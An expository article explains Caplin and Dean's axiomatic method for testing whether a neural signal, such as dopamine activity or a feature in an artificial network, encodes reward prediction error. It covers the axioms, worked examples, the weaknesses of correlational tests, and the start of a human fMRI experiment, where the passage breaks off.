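# Axiomatic tests of what a neural signal encodes: from reward prediction error in the brain to features in artificial networks

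## Why is a correlation not enough to show what a signal encodes?

A reward prediction error (RPE) is the reward received minus the reward expected. It is positive when an outcome is better than expected, negative when it is worse, and zero when the two match. Psychologists and computer scientists use it to explain learning, in which a learner should raise its expectation after a positive error and lower it after a negative one. Since the 1990s, many neuroscientists have held that the brain computes an RPE and distributes it through dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells.

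To claim that a neural signal encodes reward prediction error (RPE) is to claim that the size of the signal stands for the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. This is hard to test because reward and expectation are latent variables. Researchers cannot directly measure how rewarding a monkey finds a drop of juice or how much reward it expected, so they must infer both from data. *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics* (Caplin and Dean, 2008) addresses this problem by setting out exact conditions that any signal encoding an RPE must meet, whatever the rewards and expectations are, and describes how to test brain activity against them. Claims that part of an artificial neural network represents reward, value or belief face the same difficulty.

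### From the juice to the tone

Neuroscientists thought dopamine signaled reward itself until recordings from single neurons in monkeys changed their view. Their evidence was that rats will press a bar to stimulate the brain pathways that dopamine neurons use, often choosing this over food and sex, and that drugs blocking dopamine receptors slow an animal's learning to press a bar for food.

Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg (1993), in *Responses of Monkey Dopamine Neurons to Reward and Conditioned Stimuli*, trained two monkeys to reach for one of two levers. One light showed which lever to touch and another showed when. A correct touch earned a drop of apple juice half a second later. While the monkeys were learning the task, 25% of 76 dopamine neurons responded to the juice, but only 9% of 163 did after the monkeys had mastered it. Many of the neurons kept responding to the lights. Schultz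 and Mirenowicz (1994), in *Importance of unpredictability for reward responses in primate dopamine neurons*, found a similar shift with a sound. Three quarters of the neurons responded to unexpected drops of liquid. These neurons also responded to the liquid while the monkeys were learning a task in which a sound came before it, but after learning they responded to the sound instead.

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes trained monkeys that saw the light but got no juice because they had made a mistake. The neurons' firing dropped well below its usual rate just when the juice was due. More than a second had passed since the light, with no other stimulus in between, so the drop must depend on a stored prediction of when the juice would arrive. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* later reported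 a similar pattern in rats. Unexpected rewards raised the neurons' activity and missing rewards lowered it, although the change was significant in only 13 of 44 neurons for unexpected rewards and 7 of 44 for missing ones.

Psychologists already had a reason to expect a signal of this kind. If a light regularly comes before food, a rat learns that the light predicts food. If the experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, even though food follows it every time. This effect, called blocking, suggests that pairing two events produces learning only if the second event is surprising. Here the rat already expected the food because of the light.

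Schultz and his co-authors connected the recordings to temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology in the early 1980s. The learner keeps a running prediction V(t) of all the reward still to come in a trial, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. To check V(t) directly, the learner would have to wait for the end of the trial. But accurate predictions must agree with one another from step to step: the prediction now should equal, on average, the reward that arrives now plus the discounted prediction a moment later. The mismatch is the temporal-difference (TD) error, where r(t) is the reward at time t:

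TD error = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

Suppose the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1. Before learning, V is 0 throughout, so the error is 0 at the tone and 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 at the juice. After learning, V rises from 0 to 1 at the tone and returns to 0 after the juice, so the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 at the tone and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 at the juice. If no juice comes, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The monkeys' neurons showed these same patterns.

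The learner also uses the error to learn, adjusting each prediction on every trial in proportion to the error that follows it. The error at the juice raises the prediction for the moment just before, which produces an error one step earlier on the next trial. Over many trials the error moves back to the tone, where it stops because nothing predicts the tone.

Although the fit is close, other theories also explain much of the same evidence. In 1993 Schultz and colleagues themselves described the neurons as responding to alerting stimuli that matter for behaviour, and linked them to attention and motivation. A tone that predicts juice also catches the animal's attention, so some researchers think dopamine tracks salience, meaning how surprising or attention-grabbing an outcome is, whether good or bad. Others propose "incentive salience", a theory that separates how much an animal wants something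 from how much it likes it. Still others think dopamine guides attention and has nothing to do with processing reward. In *Neuroeconomics Lecture 1*, Dean attributes the difficulty of telling these theories apart to their use of terms such as salience and expectation, which nobody can observe.

### The usual method and four objections to it

Researchers who look for an RPE in the human brain usually supply the missing quantities themselves. They assign each outcome a reward value, often the amount of money or juice, and choose a rule for how expectations change with experience. A common rule, which *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI* describes, updates the current expectation V after each reward r by adding α(r − V), where α is a fixed fraction called the learning rate. The researchers apply this rule to the rewards a subject received to get an RPE, r − V, for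 every trial. They then search for brain regions whose activity rises and falls with that series.

O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues (2003), in *Temporal Difference Models and Reward-Related Learning in the Human Brain*, did this with thirsty people using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity. Symbols on a screen signalled a pleasant or a neutral taste. The researchers took the subjects' ratings of the juice as the reward, assumed temporal-difference learning, and found that the resulting prediction error correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a dopamine-rich region deep in the brain. Li, McClure and colleagues (2006), in *Policy Adjustment in a Dynamic Economic Game*, used the same approach in a game of 250 choices between two buttons, where the payoff usually depended on the current choice and on how often the player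 had recently chosen each button. They also reported a prediction error signal in the ventral striatum.

Caplin and Dean make four objections. One is that such a study tests two hypotheses together: that the region encodes an RPE, and that rewards and expectations follow the formulas the researchers picked. If the test fails, either hypothesis could be wrong. In one version of the game, for example, the payoff rule changed halfway and earnings dropped by about 60%. At first Li and colleagues found no region outside the visual cortex that correlated significantly with the computed errors. They suspected that the large errors around the change were dominating the analysis, so they left out the first 25 choices after the start and after the switch, and then found the correlation in the striatum. They may well have been right, if their learning rule describes settled behaviour better than it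 describes confusion. But from the first result alone, they could not tell whether the rule was wrong or the striatum did not encode an RPE.

Definitions are also flexible. Suppose a dataset favours the RPE over salience. Someone committed to the salience hypothesis can reply that the researchers measured salience badly, and with enough freedom in defining it, will find a definition that fits. The argument is then about particular formulas rather than dopamine.

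The objection that bears most directly on published results is that the usual test often has too little power to tell the hypotheses apart. Caplin and Dean simulated a run of the button game and plotted the reward alone and two RPEs over about 120 trials. One RPE came from a reinforcement-learning rule and the other from a rule that forms expectations by least squares, a standard way of fitting past data. The three lines lie almost on top of one another. A brain region that tracked only reward, or even just the money available, would therefore correlate strongly with the RPE.

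Most of the variation in an RPE is variation in reward, because rewards change sharply from trial to trial while a learned expectation moves slowly. If successive rewards are independent and the learner uses the rule above, the long-run correlation between reward and RPE is √(1 − α/2), which is 0.97 for a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.89 for a learning rate of 0.4. Two RPE series computed from the same rewards with these two learning rates correlate at 0.95. *Stimulus-Dependent Adjustment of Reward Prediction Error in the Midbrain* tried eight learning rates from 0.001 to 0.4, since the right one was not known beforehand. Across that range, the formula gives a correlation with reward of at least 0.89, though this is only a rough estimate because rewards in the button game were not independent.

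The overlap does not depend on learning. Take an experiment in which a subject wins or loses $5 and knows the odds exactly. Economists call each possible outcome a prize and each set of odds over prizes a lottery. Let r be the reward in dollars and e the expectation, so that the RPE is r − e. Because the expectations are accurate, the RPE averages zero whatever the subject expected, and it is uncorrelated with e. Two things follow. The variance of r is the variance of e plus the variance of the RPE, and the covariance between r and the RPE is just the variance of the RPE. Dividing that covariance by the two standard deviations gives

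correlation between reward and RPE = √(1 − var(e)/var(r))

If the win probabilities are now 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, each equally often, the expected rewards are −5, −2.5, 0, 2.5 and 5, with a variance of 12.5. The reward is +5 or −5 equally often overall, so its variance is 25. The correlation between reward and RPE is √0.5, or about 0.71. With only the middle three lotteries, the variance of the expected reward falls to about 4.2 and the correlation rises to about 0.91. The two omitted lotteries are those on which the hypotheses disagree most, since a sure gain of $5 gives a reward of 5 but an RPE of 0.

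Noise makes the problem worse. If a region encodes only reward, and scanner noise lowers its correlation with reward to 0.30, its correlation with the RPE in the three-lottery design is 0.27. A researcher who computed only the correlation with the RPE would see a respectable value and might wrongly report that the region encodes a prediction error.

*A simple solution for model comparison in bold imaging* (Erdeniz, Rohe and colleagues, 2013) discusses this problem as multicollinearity, in which a regression has trouble separating the effects of variables that move together. One remedy is to enter the outcome and the expectation as separate variables, because an RPE should rise with the outcome and fall with the expectation. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* applied that check to the striatum and found both effects. This is much better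 evidence than a single correlation, because a signal of reward alone would not pass the check. However, the expectation in such an analysis comes from a learning model that the researchers assumed, so the joint-test objection still applies.

Researchers can also fit several models and keep the one that fits best. Caplin and Dean's remaining objection is to these comparisons, which they call horse races. Statisticians disagree about how to compare two models when neither is a special case of the other. Even if one model clearly fits best, it has been compared only with the other models researchers thought to include, and it may still differ from the data in some systematic way.

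None of this refutes the idea that dopamine encodes an RPE, and Caplin and Dean consider the correlations a good reason to study dopamine further. The monkey recordings already contain the start of a better test. When the expected juice did not come, the neurons fired less than usual, even though the monkey also receives nothing at most other moments of the day. A signal that depended only on reward received could not do that, whatever value we assigned to a drop of juice and whatever learning rate we chose.

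### What would the theory forbid?

Economists had met the same problem long before, with utility. Early writers wanted to know what makes goods valuable, and some hoped for an instrument to measure utility. Vilfredo Pareto observed that it only matters whether a person finds one thing better than, worse than or as good as another, not by how much. But preferences are as unobservable as utilities. In 1938 Paul Samuelson asked what a person's choices would have to look like if that person were maximising some utility. The theory would be empty if no pattern of choices could contradict it, but Samuelson and others showed that some patterns do. In the simplest case, choosing x over y on one occasion and y over x on another contradicts the theory. This approach is called revealed preference.

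Dean (2010), in *Axiomatic Models in Economics and Neuroscience*, illustrates it with three imaginary people who choose among snacks.

| Snacks on offer | Algenon takes | Brittney takes | Colvin takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffa Cakes, Kit Kat | Jaffa Cakes | Jaffa Cakes | Jaffa Cakes |
| Kit Kat, Lays | Kit Kat | Kit Kat | Kit Kat |
| Lays, Jaffa Cakes | Lays | Jaffa Cakes | Jaffa Cakes |
| All three | Jaffa Cakes | Kit Kat | Jaffa Cakes |

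The usual method is to guess a utility function, perhaps based on calories or sugar, and check whether it predicts the choices. A failure rules out only that function. The axiomatic method is to check whether any set of utilities could produce the choices in the table. No utilities fit Algenon's three pairwise choices, because they form a cycle that would require Jaffa Cakes to have a higher utility than themselves. None fit Brittney's choices either, because Brittney prefers Jaffa Cakes to Kit Kat when those are the only two options but reverses the preference when Lays is added. Colvin's choices fit utilities of 3, 2 and 1.

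The rule that separates Colvin from the others is that a person who picks an item from a set must also pick it from any smaller set that contains it. Anyone who maximises a fixed utility obeys this rule, since the best item in a large set is also the best in any smaller set that includes it. Conversely, if a person obeys the rule, the snack they choose from all three must also be their choice against each of the other two, so their pairwise choices cannot form a cycle. The choices then rank the snacks, and any numbers in the same order will serve as utilities. Given choices from every subset, testing the rule therefore tests the entire theory. There are 24 ways to fill in a column of the table. If no two snacks tie, only six of them match a ranking, so the theory rules out the other 18.

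The method also shows that only the order of the inferred utilities is meaningful. Utilities of 354, 0 and −110,020 explain Colvin's choices exactly as well as 3, 2 and 1, so the data don't support a statement such as "Jaffa Cakes are three times as good as Lays". The method also identifies theories that no set of choices could contradict. One example is the theory that people look through the options one at a time, in an order that can change from one choice to the next, and take the first that is good enough. Under this theory, every column is possible.

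Dean also uses snacks to show that a regression can detect a real average relationship even when the pattern that the theory requires is missing. Someone might want fewer calories on weekdays and more at weekends. Because there are more weekdays than weekend days, a regression of their choices on calories could well yield a significant negative coefficient. But their choices reverse twice a week, so no single utility function describes them.

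Caplin and Dean apply Samuelson's question to dopamine. They note in *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning* that economists infer reward from choices, whereas neuroscientists rely on intuition about experience, such as the assumption that a thirsty monkey finds juice rewarding. Without assuming anything about how rewarding juice or money is, they ask whether one can assign reward values to prizes and lotteries so that the signal rises with the reward received, falls with the reward expected, and stays constant whenever the two match. Their answer is a few axioms, meaning testable conditions on measurements rather than self-evident truths.

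This test is deliberately weaker than the usual one, which also requires the rewards and expectations to follow a specified formula. A failure is therefore more informative, because a signal that breaks the conditions cannot fit any version of the theory, whatever the learning rate. Caplin and Dean describe an experiment that uses the five lotteries from the example above, with prizes of plus and minus $5, and in which subjects are in the scanner when they find out which prize they have won. The researchers need no theory of how the subjects learned what to expect, but they do have to assume that the reward value of each prize and the beliefs about each lottery stay the same throughout the experiment.

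### Features and probes in artificial networks

An artificial neural network, like those behind today's language models, consists of layers of simple units. For a given input, each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. Researchers can record every activation exactly, a level of detail that no brain scanner provides. They look for meaning in single units, often called neurons by analogy with the brain, and in directions, which are weighted combinations of many activations. They call a neuron or direction a feature when they take it to stand for something.

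Researchers commonly use two methods to investigate what an artificial network's activations encode. If they have a particular quantity in mind, they can train a probe, a small and often linear model that predicts the quantity from the activations, and then check its accuracy on new inputs. Otherwise, they can use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activations into many features, with only a few active at once, and then name each feature after the inputs that activate it most. Either way, the evidence is a correlation between the activations and something the researcher has computed or described.

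The lottery example also applies to artificial networks. Suppose that a network receives lotteries with win probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and that its activations hold the reward r but not the expectation. A probe trained to read the RPE will still reach a correlation of 0.91. Now suppose that the activations hold r and the win probability p in separate places. The expectation is 10p − 5, so the RPE is r − 10p + 5, which a linear probe can compute perfectly from r and p. The probe itself may be doing the subtraction, so its perfect score does not show whether the network ever compares the reward with the expectation.

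## What conditions define a reward prediction error?

Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics*, built a theory using only what researchers can observe: which prize a person received, which lottery it came from and how large the signal was. The theory defines what it means for a signal to encode a reward prediction error and identifies the response patterns that the definition rules out.

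### Prizes, lotteries and responses

The theory covers prizes of any kind, such as money or juice, and lotteries over them. A lottery is certain if it gives one prize with probability 1, and e_z is the certain lottery that gives prize z.

The response function δ(z, p) is the size of the signal when a person who holds lottery p learns that it has yielded prize z. Caplin and Dean wrote the theory with dopamine in mind, but Dean notes that δ can be measured with an electrode in a single neuron or with a brain scanner. The theory treats each response as an exact number, so applying it to real measurements, which contain noise, requires statistics.

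The response function has gaps because nobody can measure the response to a prize that a lottery never gives, such as losing $5 from a lottery that always pays $5. Caplin and Dean trace many of the mathematical difficulties in their theory to these gaps, which also make three prizes much harder to handle than two.

### The three requirements of an RPE model

An RPE model assigns every lottery p a number r(p), the reward the person expects from it. It also needs a number for the reward of actually receiving a prize z. Caplin and Dean use r(e_z), the reward expected from getting z for certain. They call this a basic rationality assumption, since it means that a prize is exactly as rewarding as someone sure of getting it expects. Below, r(z) is short for r(e_z).

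The model also contains a function E, which turns the reward received and the reward expected into a response. It must meet three requirements:

1. The two reward numbers determine the response: δ(z, p) = E(r(z), r(p)).
2. E rises strictly with the reward received and falls strictly with the reward expected.
3. When the two rewards match, the response is always the same: E(x, x) = E(y, y) for the rewards x and y of any two prizes.

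Under the first requirement, nothing else about a lottery, such as its riskiness, can affect the signal. If a safe lottery and a risky one have the same expected reward, a prize that both can yield must evoke the same response whichever lottery it comes from.

The model puts few other limits on E. E need not be the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. If all the reward numbers are positive, it could be their ratio, which also rises with the reward received, falls with the reward expected and equals 1 whenever they match. E could also be more sensitive to good surprises than to bad ones, as some researchers suspect dopamine neurons are. Caplin and Dean regard the model's requirements as the weakest form of the hypothesis, which anyone who believes that dopamine encodes an RPE would have to accept.

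*Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* measured bodily responses to expected and unexpected outcomes, and used an axiomatic test instead of a linear regression to analyze them. One reason was that the known relation between prediction errors and neural signals is highly non-linear, so a linear regression would probably be inadequate.

### The axioms, and why an RPE must obey them

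The definition still refers to r and E, which nobody can observe. The axioms refer only to δ.

Coherent Prize Dominance (A1) concerns two prizes, z and w, and two lotteries, p and q, that can each yield both prizes:

if δ(z, p) > δ(w, p), then δ(z, q) > δ(w, q)

In words, if one prize evokes a larger response than another when drawn from one lottery, it must do so when drawn from any lottery that can yield both. To see why an RPE satisfies this condition, suppose that z evokes a larger response than w when drawn from p. The expected reward r(p) is the same for both prizes, and E rises with the reward received, so r(z) must be greater than r(w). When the prizes are drawn from q, the expected reward is again the same for both, so z must again evoke the larger response.

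Coherent Lottery Dominance (A2) makes the corresponding demand on lotteries. For the same prizes and lotteries:

if δ(z, p) > δ(z, q), then δ(w, p) > δ(w, q)

If a prize evokes a larger response when it comes from lottery p than when it comes from lottery q, so must every other prize w that both lotteries can yield. The reward received is the same in both cases, and E falls as the expected reward rises, so r(p) must be lower than r(q). Prize w must then also evoke a larger response when it comes from p, because the person expected less.

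No Surprise Equivalence (A3) concerns certain lotteries. For any prizes z and w:

δ(z, e_z) = δ(w, e_w)

Fully expected prizes must all evoke the same response, however good or bad they are. The model gives δ(z, e_z) = E(r(z), r(z)) and δ(w, e_w) = E(r(w), r(w)), and its third requirement makes these equal.

These arguments prove that the axioms are necessary: every signal that fits an RPE model obeys them.

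With two prizes, researchers can check the axioms on a graph. Dean puts the probability of winning on the horizontal axis and draws one line for the response to a win and another for the response to a loss. Under A1, the lines do not cross. Under A2, they slope in the same direction. Under A3, the right end of the win line is at the same height as the left end of the loss line.

If the win line lies above the loss line and each line keeps a single direction from a certain loss to a certain win, A2 and A3 together require both lines to fall. A2 alone would also allow both to rise. But the response would then increase from a certain loss to a loss from an uncertain lottery, then to a win from that lottery, and then to a certain win, which contradicts A3.

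### A worked example with two prizes

For the experiment with prizes of plus and minus $5, let p now be the probability of winning. If reward is the number of dollars, the expected reward is again 10p − 5. The RPE is therefore 5 − (10p − 5) = 10(1 − p) for a win and −5 − (10p − 5) = −10p for a loss.

The five lotteries yield eight responses, because nobody can win when p is 0 or lose when p is 1. The table compares the responses of an RPE signal, a signal of reward alone, and a signal of salience, defined here as the absolute value of the RPE.

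| Signal | Outcome | p = 0 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPE | Win | – | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| RPE | Loss | 0 | −2.5 | −5 | −7.5 | – |
| Reward alone | Win | – | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reward alone | Loss | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | – |
| Salience | Win | – | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Salience | Loss | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | – |

The RPE satisfies all three axioms. In each uncertain lottery, a win evokes a larger response than a loss. Both responses fall as winning becomes more likely, and a certain win and a certain loss both evoke a response of 0.

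A signal of reward alone passes A1, because a win always evokes a larger response than a loss. It also passes A2, but only because A2 applies when the same prize evokes different responses from two lotteries, which never happens with this signal. It fails A3, because a certain win evokes 5 and a certain loss evokes −5. A signal of expected reward alone would fail A3 for the same reason. Without lotteries whose outcome is certain, the axioms could not distinguish a pure reward signal from an RPE.

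A salience signal gives the opposite results. When p is 0.25, a win is the rarer outcome and evokes a response of 7.5, against 2.5 for a loss. When p is 0.75, the two responses swap, so the lines cross and the signal fails A1. It fails A2 because a win evokes a larger response at 0.25 than at 0.75, while a loss evokes a smaller one. It passes A3 because neither certain outcome is surprising.

The salience hypothesis fails in this way under any formula that treats rarer outcomes as more salient. Caplin and Dean make the same argument with two lotteries. The first gives a 1% chance of prize z and a 99% chance of another prize, and the second reverses the odds. Any such formula would rank z as more salient than the other prize in the first lottery and less salient in the second.

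No axiom follows from the other two, because a signal can fail any one of them alone. A signal that encodes only reward fails only A3. A signal would fail only A2 if it responded to wins with 7.5, 5 and 2.5 at the three uncertain lotteries, to losses at the same lotteries with −7.5, −5 and −2.5, and to both certain outcomes with 0. Another would fail only A1 if it responded to wins with 7, 5 and 1, to losses with 6, 4 and 2, and to both certain outcomes with 0.

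A1 and A2 apply only to the six responses from uncertain lotteries. If no two of these responses are equal, they can fall in 720 different orders, of which A1 and A2 allow only 60, or one in 12. A1 requires the same outcome, either the win or the loss, to evoke the larger response for all three lotteries, which leaves two possibilities. A2 requires the lotteries to have the same ranking for wins as for losses, which leaves six possible rankings. For each of these 12 combinations, there are five ways to combine the win and loss rankings into one order. A3 then requires the two remaining responses to be exactly equal.

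### With two prizes, the axioms are also sufficient

With two prizes, A1, A2 and A3 are sufficient as well as necessary, so any signal that satisfies them fits the theory. Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Economic Insights from “Neuroeconomic” Data*, state this as a theorem: for a finite set of lotteries over two prizes, an RPE model exists if and only if the responses satisfy all three conditions. One can prove it by building the reward numbers from the responses.

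By A3, both prizes evoke the same response, c, when they are certain. Every uncertain lottery can yield either prize, so by A1 either the same prize evokes the larger response in every such lottery or the two prizes always tie. Suppose they don't tie, and let z be the prize that evokes the larger response and w the other.

We first define r for the uncertain lotteries. A larger response to the same prize implies a lower expectation, so we set r(p) = −δ(z, p). This uses only the responses to z, but A2 ensures that the responses to w rank the lotteries the same way, including any ties.

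The number for prize z follows in the same way from its certain lottery: r(z) = −δ(z, e_z) = −c.

The number r(w) must fit the responses that prize w evokes. If w evokes a response above c when drawn from a lottery, it was a pleasant surprise, so r(w) must be higher than that lottery's number. If the response is below c, w was a disappointment, and r(w) must be lower. If the response is exactly c, the two numbers must be equal. These conditions cannot conflict, because A2 ensures that every lottery from which w is a pleasant surprise has a lower number than every lottery from which it is a disappointment. We can also always set r(w) below r(z), because whenever w evokes a response of c or more from a lottery, z evokes a response above c from it, so that lottery's number is already below −c.

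Finally, let E equal the measured response wherever there is one. By construction, these values rise with the reward received, fall with the reward expected, and equal c when the two match. This leaves E undefined for two impossible events, receiving z from the certain lottery for w and receiving w from the certain lottery for z. Since there are finitely many measured responses and they are already in the right order, we can always choose the missing values to keep that order. If the two prizes always tie, the same construction works with both of them at −c.

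For the RPE in the table, the construction assigns −7.5, −5 and −2.5 to the uncertain lotteries and 0 to the win. The loss is a disappointment from every uncertain lottery, so its number must be below −7.5. If we choose −10, the five numbers are the true expected rewards in dollars minus 5, and each response equals the reward received minus the reward expected.

But −1,000 would work equally well for the loss, with a different function E. The data determine only the order of the reward numbers, as with the utilities that economists infer from choices. Caplin and Dean stress this because neuroscientists often take a larger dopamine response to show a proportionally larger difference in reward. In the table, the response to a win is three times as large at 0.25 as at 0.75, but under the basic model we cannot conclude that the win at 0.25 exceeded expectations by three times as much.

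### Why three prizes are harder

With three prizes, a signal can satisfy every axiom and still fit no RPE model. Suppose an experiment uses prizes z, w and v and three uncertain lotteries, each with two possible prizes. All certain prizes evoke equal responses, and the other responses are as follows.

| Lottery | Response to z | Response to w | Response to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 5 | – | 0 |
| q | 4 | 3 | – |
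| s | – | 2 | 1 |

A1 and A2 apply only when two lotteries can both yield the same two prizes. Here, any two of the uncertain lotteries share only one prize, so the signal passes both axioms by default. It also passes A3.

In an RPE model, a given prize evokes a larger response when the expected reward r is lower. Prize z evokes a larger response from p than from q, so r(p) < r(q). Prize w evokes a larger response from q than from s, so r(q) < r(s). Prize v evokes a larger response from s than from p, so r(s) < r(p). These inequalities form a cycle, like Algenon's snack choices, so no RPE model can fit the responses. Every response is consistent with ranking z above w above v, so the contradiction comes from ranking p, q and s.

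Checking for cycles would not be enough, because some contradictions do not involve one:

| Lottery | Response to z | Response to w | Response to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2 | – | 1 |
| q | – | 3 | 0 |
| t | 5 | 4 | – |

The responses under lottery t show that z is more rewarding than w, and the responses to v show that p has a lower expected reward than q. Receiving z from p should therefore evoke a larger response than receiving w from q, but the first response is 2 and the second is 3. This happens even though the lotteries and the prizes each fall into a consistent order, with t the lowest lottery and q the highest.

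Caplin and Dean fill the gap with two further conditions, which apply to an idealised experiment that covers every possible lottery. Uniform continuity (A4) requires that sufficiently small changes in the prize or the lottery produce only small changes in the response, with the same threshold for "sufficiently small" everywhere. Separation (A5) requires that if two prizes evoke different responses from some lottery, the difference between their responses stays above some fixed positive amount across all lotteries that can yield both. Caplin and Dean prove that a signal satisfying A4 and A5 fits an RPE model if and only if it also satisfies A1, A2 and A3.

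A continuous signal with the responses in the table cannot satisfy A2 on all lotteries. Suppose each of the three lotteries also has a tiny chance of yielding the prize it lacks. If that chance is small enough, continuity ensures that each response in the table changes by less than 0.5. The inequalities that produced the cycle all involve differences of 1, so they still hold. Each of the three lotteries can now yield every prize, so A2 applies to all of them. Since z evokes a larger response from p than from q, A2 requires that w does too. Since w also evokes a larger response from q than from s, it must evoke a larger response from p than from s, and A2 then requires the same of v. But v evokes about 0 from p and about 1 from s, so the signal violates A2.

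More generally, continuity lets us assign a response to an impossible event, such as receiving w from a lottery that cannot yield it, by looking at the response to w in lotteries that give it a smaller and smaller chance. Separation prevents the difference between the responses to two prizes from disappearing as that chance approaches zero.

A real experiment covers only a few lotteries, so researchers cannot rely on responses to neighbouring ones. They can avoid this problem by using two prizes, as Caplin and Dean did, or more prizes if each uncertain lottery can yield all of them. A1 then ranks all the prizes and A2 ranks all the lotteries, so the proof for two prizes carries over. Each prize again gets a number above those of the lotteries from which it is a pleasant surprise and below those of the lotteries from which it is a disappointment.

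### Stricter models

The basic model is meant as a starting point. *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (Caplin, 2010) proposes amending the theory when data violate the axioms and refining it when data satisfy them. Caplin and Dean describe several refinements, each adding an assumption about r or E.

One is that the signal depends on the literal difference between the two rewards:

δ(z, p) = G(r(z) − r(p))

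where G is any strictly increasing function. Caplin and Dean call this the minimum needed to speak of reward differences at all. It is stricter than the basic model because equal responses now imply equal differences, and equal differences must add up. Suppose that three prizes and three lotteries give these responses, with equal responses to certain prizes:

| Lottery | Response to z | Response to w | Response to v |
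|---|---|---|---|
| p | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| q | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| s | 3 | 2 | 0 |

These responses satisfy A1, A2 and A3, and because every lottery can yield every prize, they fit an RPE model. But suppose the signal encoded the literal difference between actual and expected reward. Since z from q evokes the same response as w from p, the difference in reward between z and w would equal the difference in expected reward between q and p. Similarly, since w from s matches v from q, the difference between w and v would equal the difference between s and q. Adding these equations shows that the difference between z and v would equal the difference between s and p, so z from s would evoke the same response as v from p. Those responses are 3 and 4, so no literal difference can explain this signal.

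An experiment with two prizes cannot reveal such a failure, because it has only one difference between prizes to measure. Researchers can always stretch or compress the scale of expected rewards until that difference is the same size everywhere, so any finite set of responses to two prizes that fits the basic model also fits this stricter one. To use dopamine to measure how much better one outcome is than another, researchers need at least three prizes or an assumption about G.

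Another refinement requires the expected reward of a lottery to be the mathematical mean of the rewards of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. With two prizes:

r(p) = p·r(win) + (1 − p)·r(loss)

The basic model does not require expected rewards to be related to the odds in this way. Suppose the responses to uncertain lotteries are those in the RPE table, but both certain outcomes evoke a response of 20. This signal passes all three axioms. An RPE model can fit it only with expectations that few people would call sensible. Every uncertain lottery must have a higher expected reward than a certain win, so even winning an uncertain lottery is worse than expected.

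The mean rules this out because it always lies between the rewards of the two prizes. If winning is more rewarding than losing, a win from an uncertain lottery must evoke a larger response than a certain outcome, and a loss must evoke a smaller one. Both responses must also fall as the probability of winning rises. In the experiment with five lotteries, these conditions fix the full order of responses, from largest to smallest: a win at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, then either certain outcome, then a loss at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

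A3 makes the responses to the two certain outcomes equal. If there are no other ties, this leaves seven distinct responses, which can fall in 5,040 orders. The basic model permits 420 of these, because the shared response to certain outcomes can take any of seven places in each of the 60 permitted orders of the other six. Requiring a literal difference still permits all 420. Requiring a mathematical mean permits only the order above and its mirror image, which applies to someone who finds losing more rewarding.

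With more prizes, the mean also requires a condition that economists call independence. In the theory of choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, someone who prefers lottery p to lottery q must also prefer a mixture of p and a third lottery to a mixture of q and that lottery in the same proportions. For a signal, independence means that if a prize evokes a larger response when it comes from p than when it comes from q, it must still do so after both lotteries are mixed with the third. Economists have good reason to treat independence as a separate hypothesis, because their experiments on choice, beginning with those of Maurice Allais in 1953, found behaviour that the mean cannot explain.

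Caplin and Dean also define a model that links the signal to behaviour, in which people choose the lottery with the highest expected reward, r(p). The signal responds less to a given prize when the expected reward is higher, so the model makes the slightly surprising prediction that people will choose the lottery in which each prize produces a smaller response. Caplin and Dean leave this choice rule out of the basic model because they think dopamine is more likely to be one of several influences on choice.

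None of these models describes how expectations change with experience. Dean considers a 2004 model by Redish, in which the response is again a reward minus an expectation, but a learning rule updates the expectation after each trial. If researchers record only the prize and the lottery on each trial, this model can fit any responses, because the expectation for a lottery can differ between trials. To test the model, they must also record the history of prizes from each lottery.

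Dean suggests three conditions, which he calls pseudo-axioms, for such data. First, if one prize evokes a larger response than another after one history, it must do so after every history. Second, replacing a prize in the history with a better one must lower the response to the next prize, because the person now expects more. Third, the effect of a replacement must be smaller the further back it is in the history. For example, suppose the learning rate is 0.4 and a win of $5 replaces a loss of $5. This lowers the next RPE by 0.4 × 10 = 4 if the replacement was on the most recent trial with that lottery, by 2.4 if it was one trial earlier, and by 1.44 if it was two trials earlier.

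## Do the reward signals of humans and rats meet the conditions?

Caplin and Dean carried out the five-lottery experiment with two neuroscientists, Paul Glimcher and Robb Rutledge. They could not measure dopamine directly in people, so they used fMRI to record activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small part of the ventral striatum that is rich in dopamine receptors. *Measuring Beliefs and Rewards* (Caplin, Dean and colleagues, 2010) reports that this activity satisfied the axioms. The same four researchers also found that activity in the anterior insula did not satisfy them. A later experiment in rats applied the test to dopamine itself.

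### Winning and losing $5 in a scanner

Fourteen people took part, but two moved too much in the scanner, which left 12. Each subject played 64 practice trials outside the scanner and then 256 trials inside it, over two sessions. The prizes of plus and minus $5 and the five win probabilities were the same as in the worked example. On each trial the subject saw two options, one from an "observation set" and one from a "decoy set". For the scanner sessions, subjects received a $35 fee and a $100 endowment, and the outcome of every trial raised or lowered their final payment.

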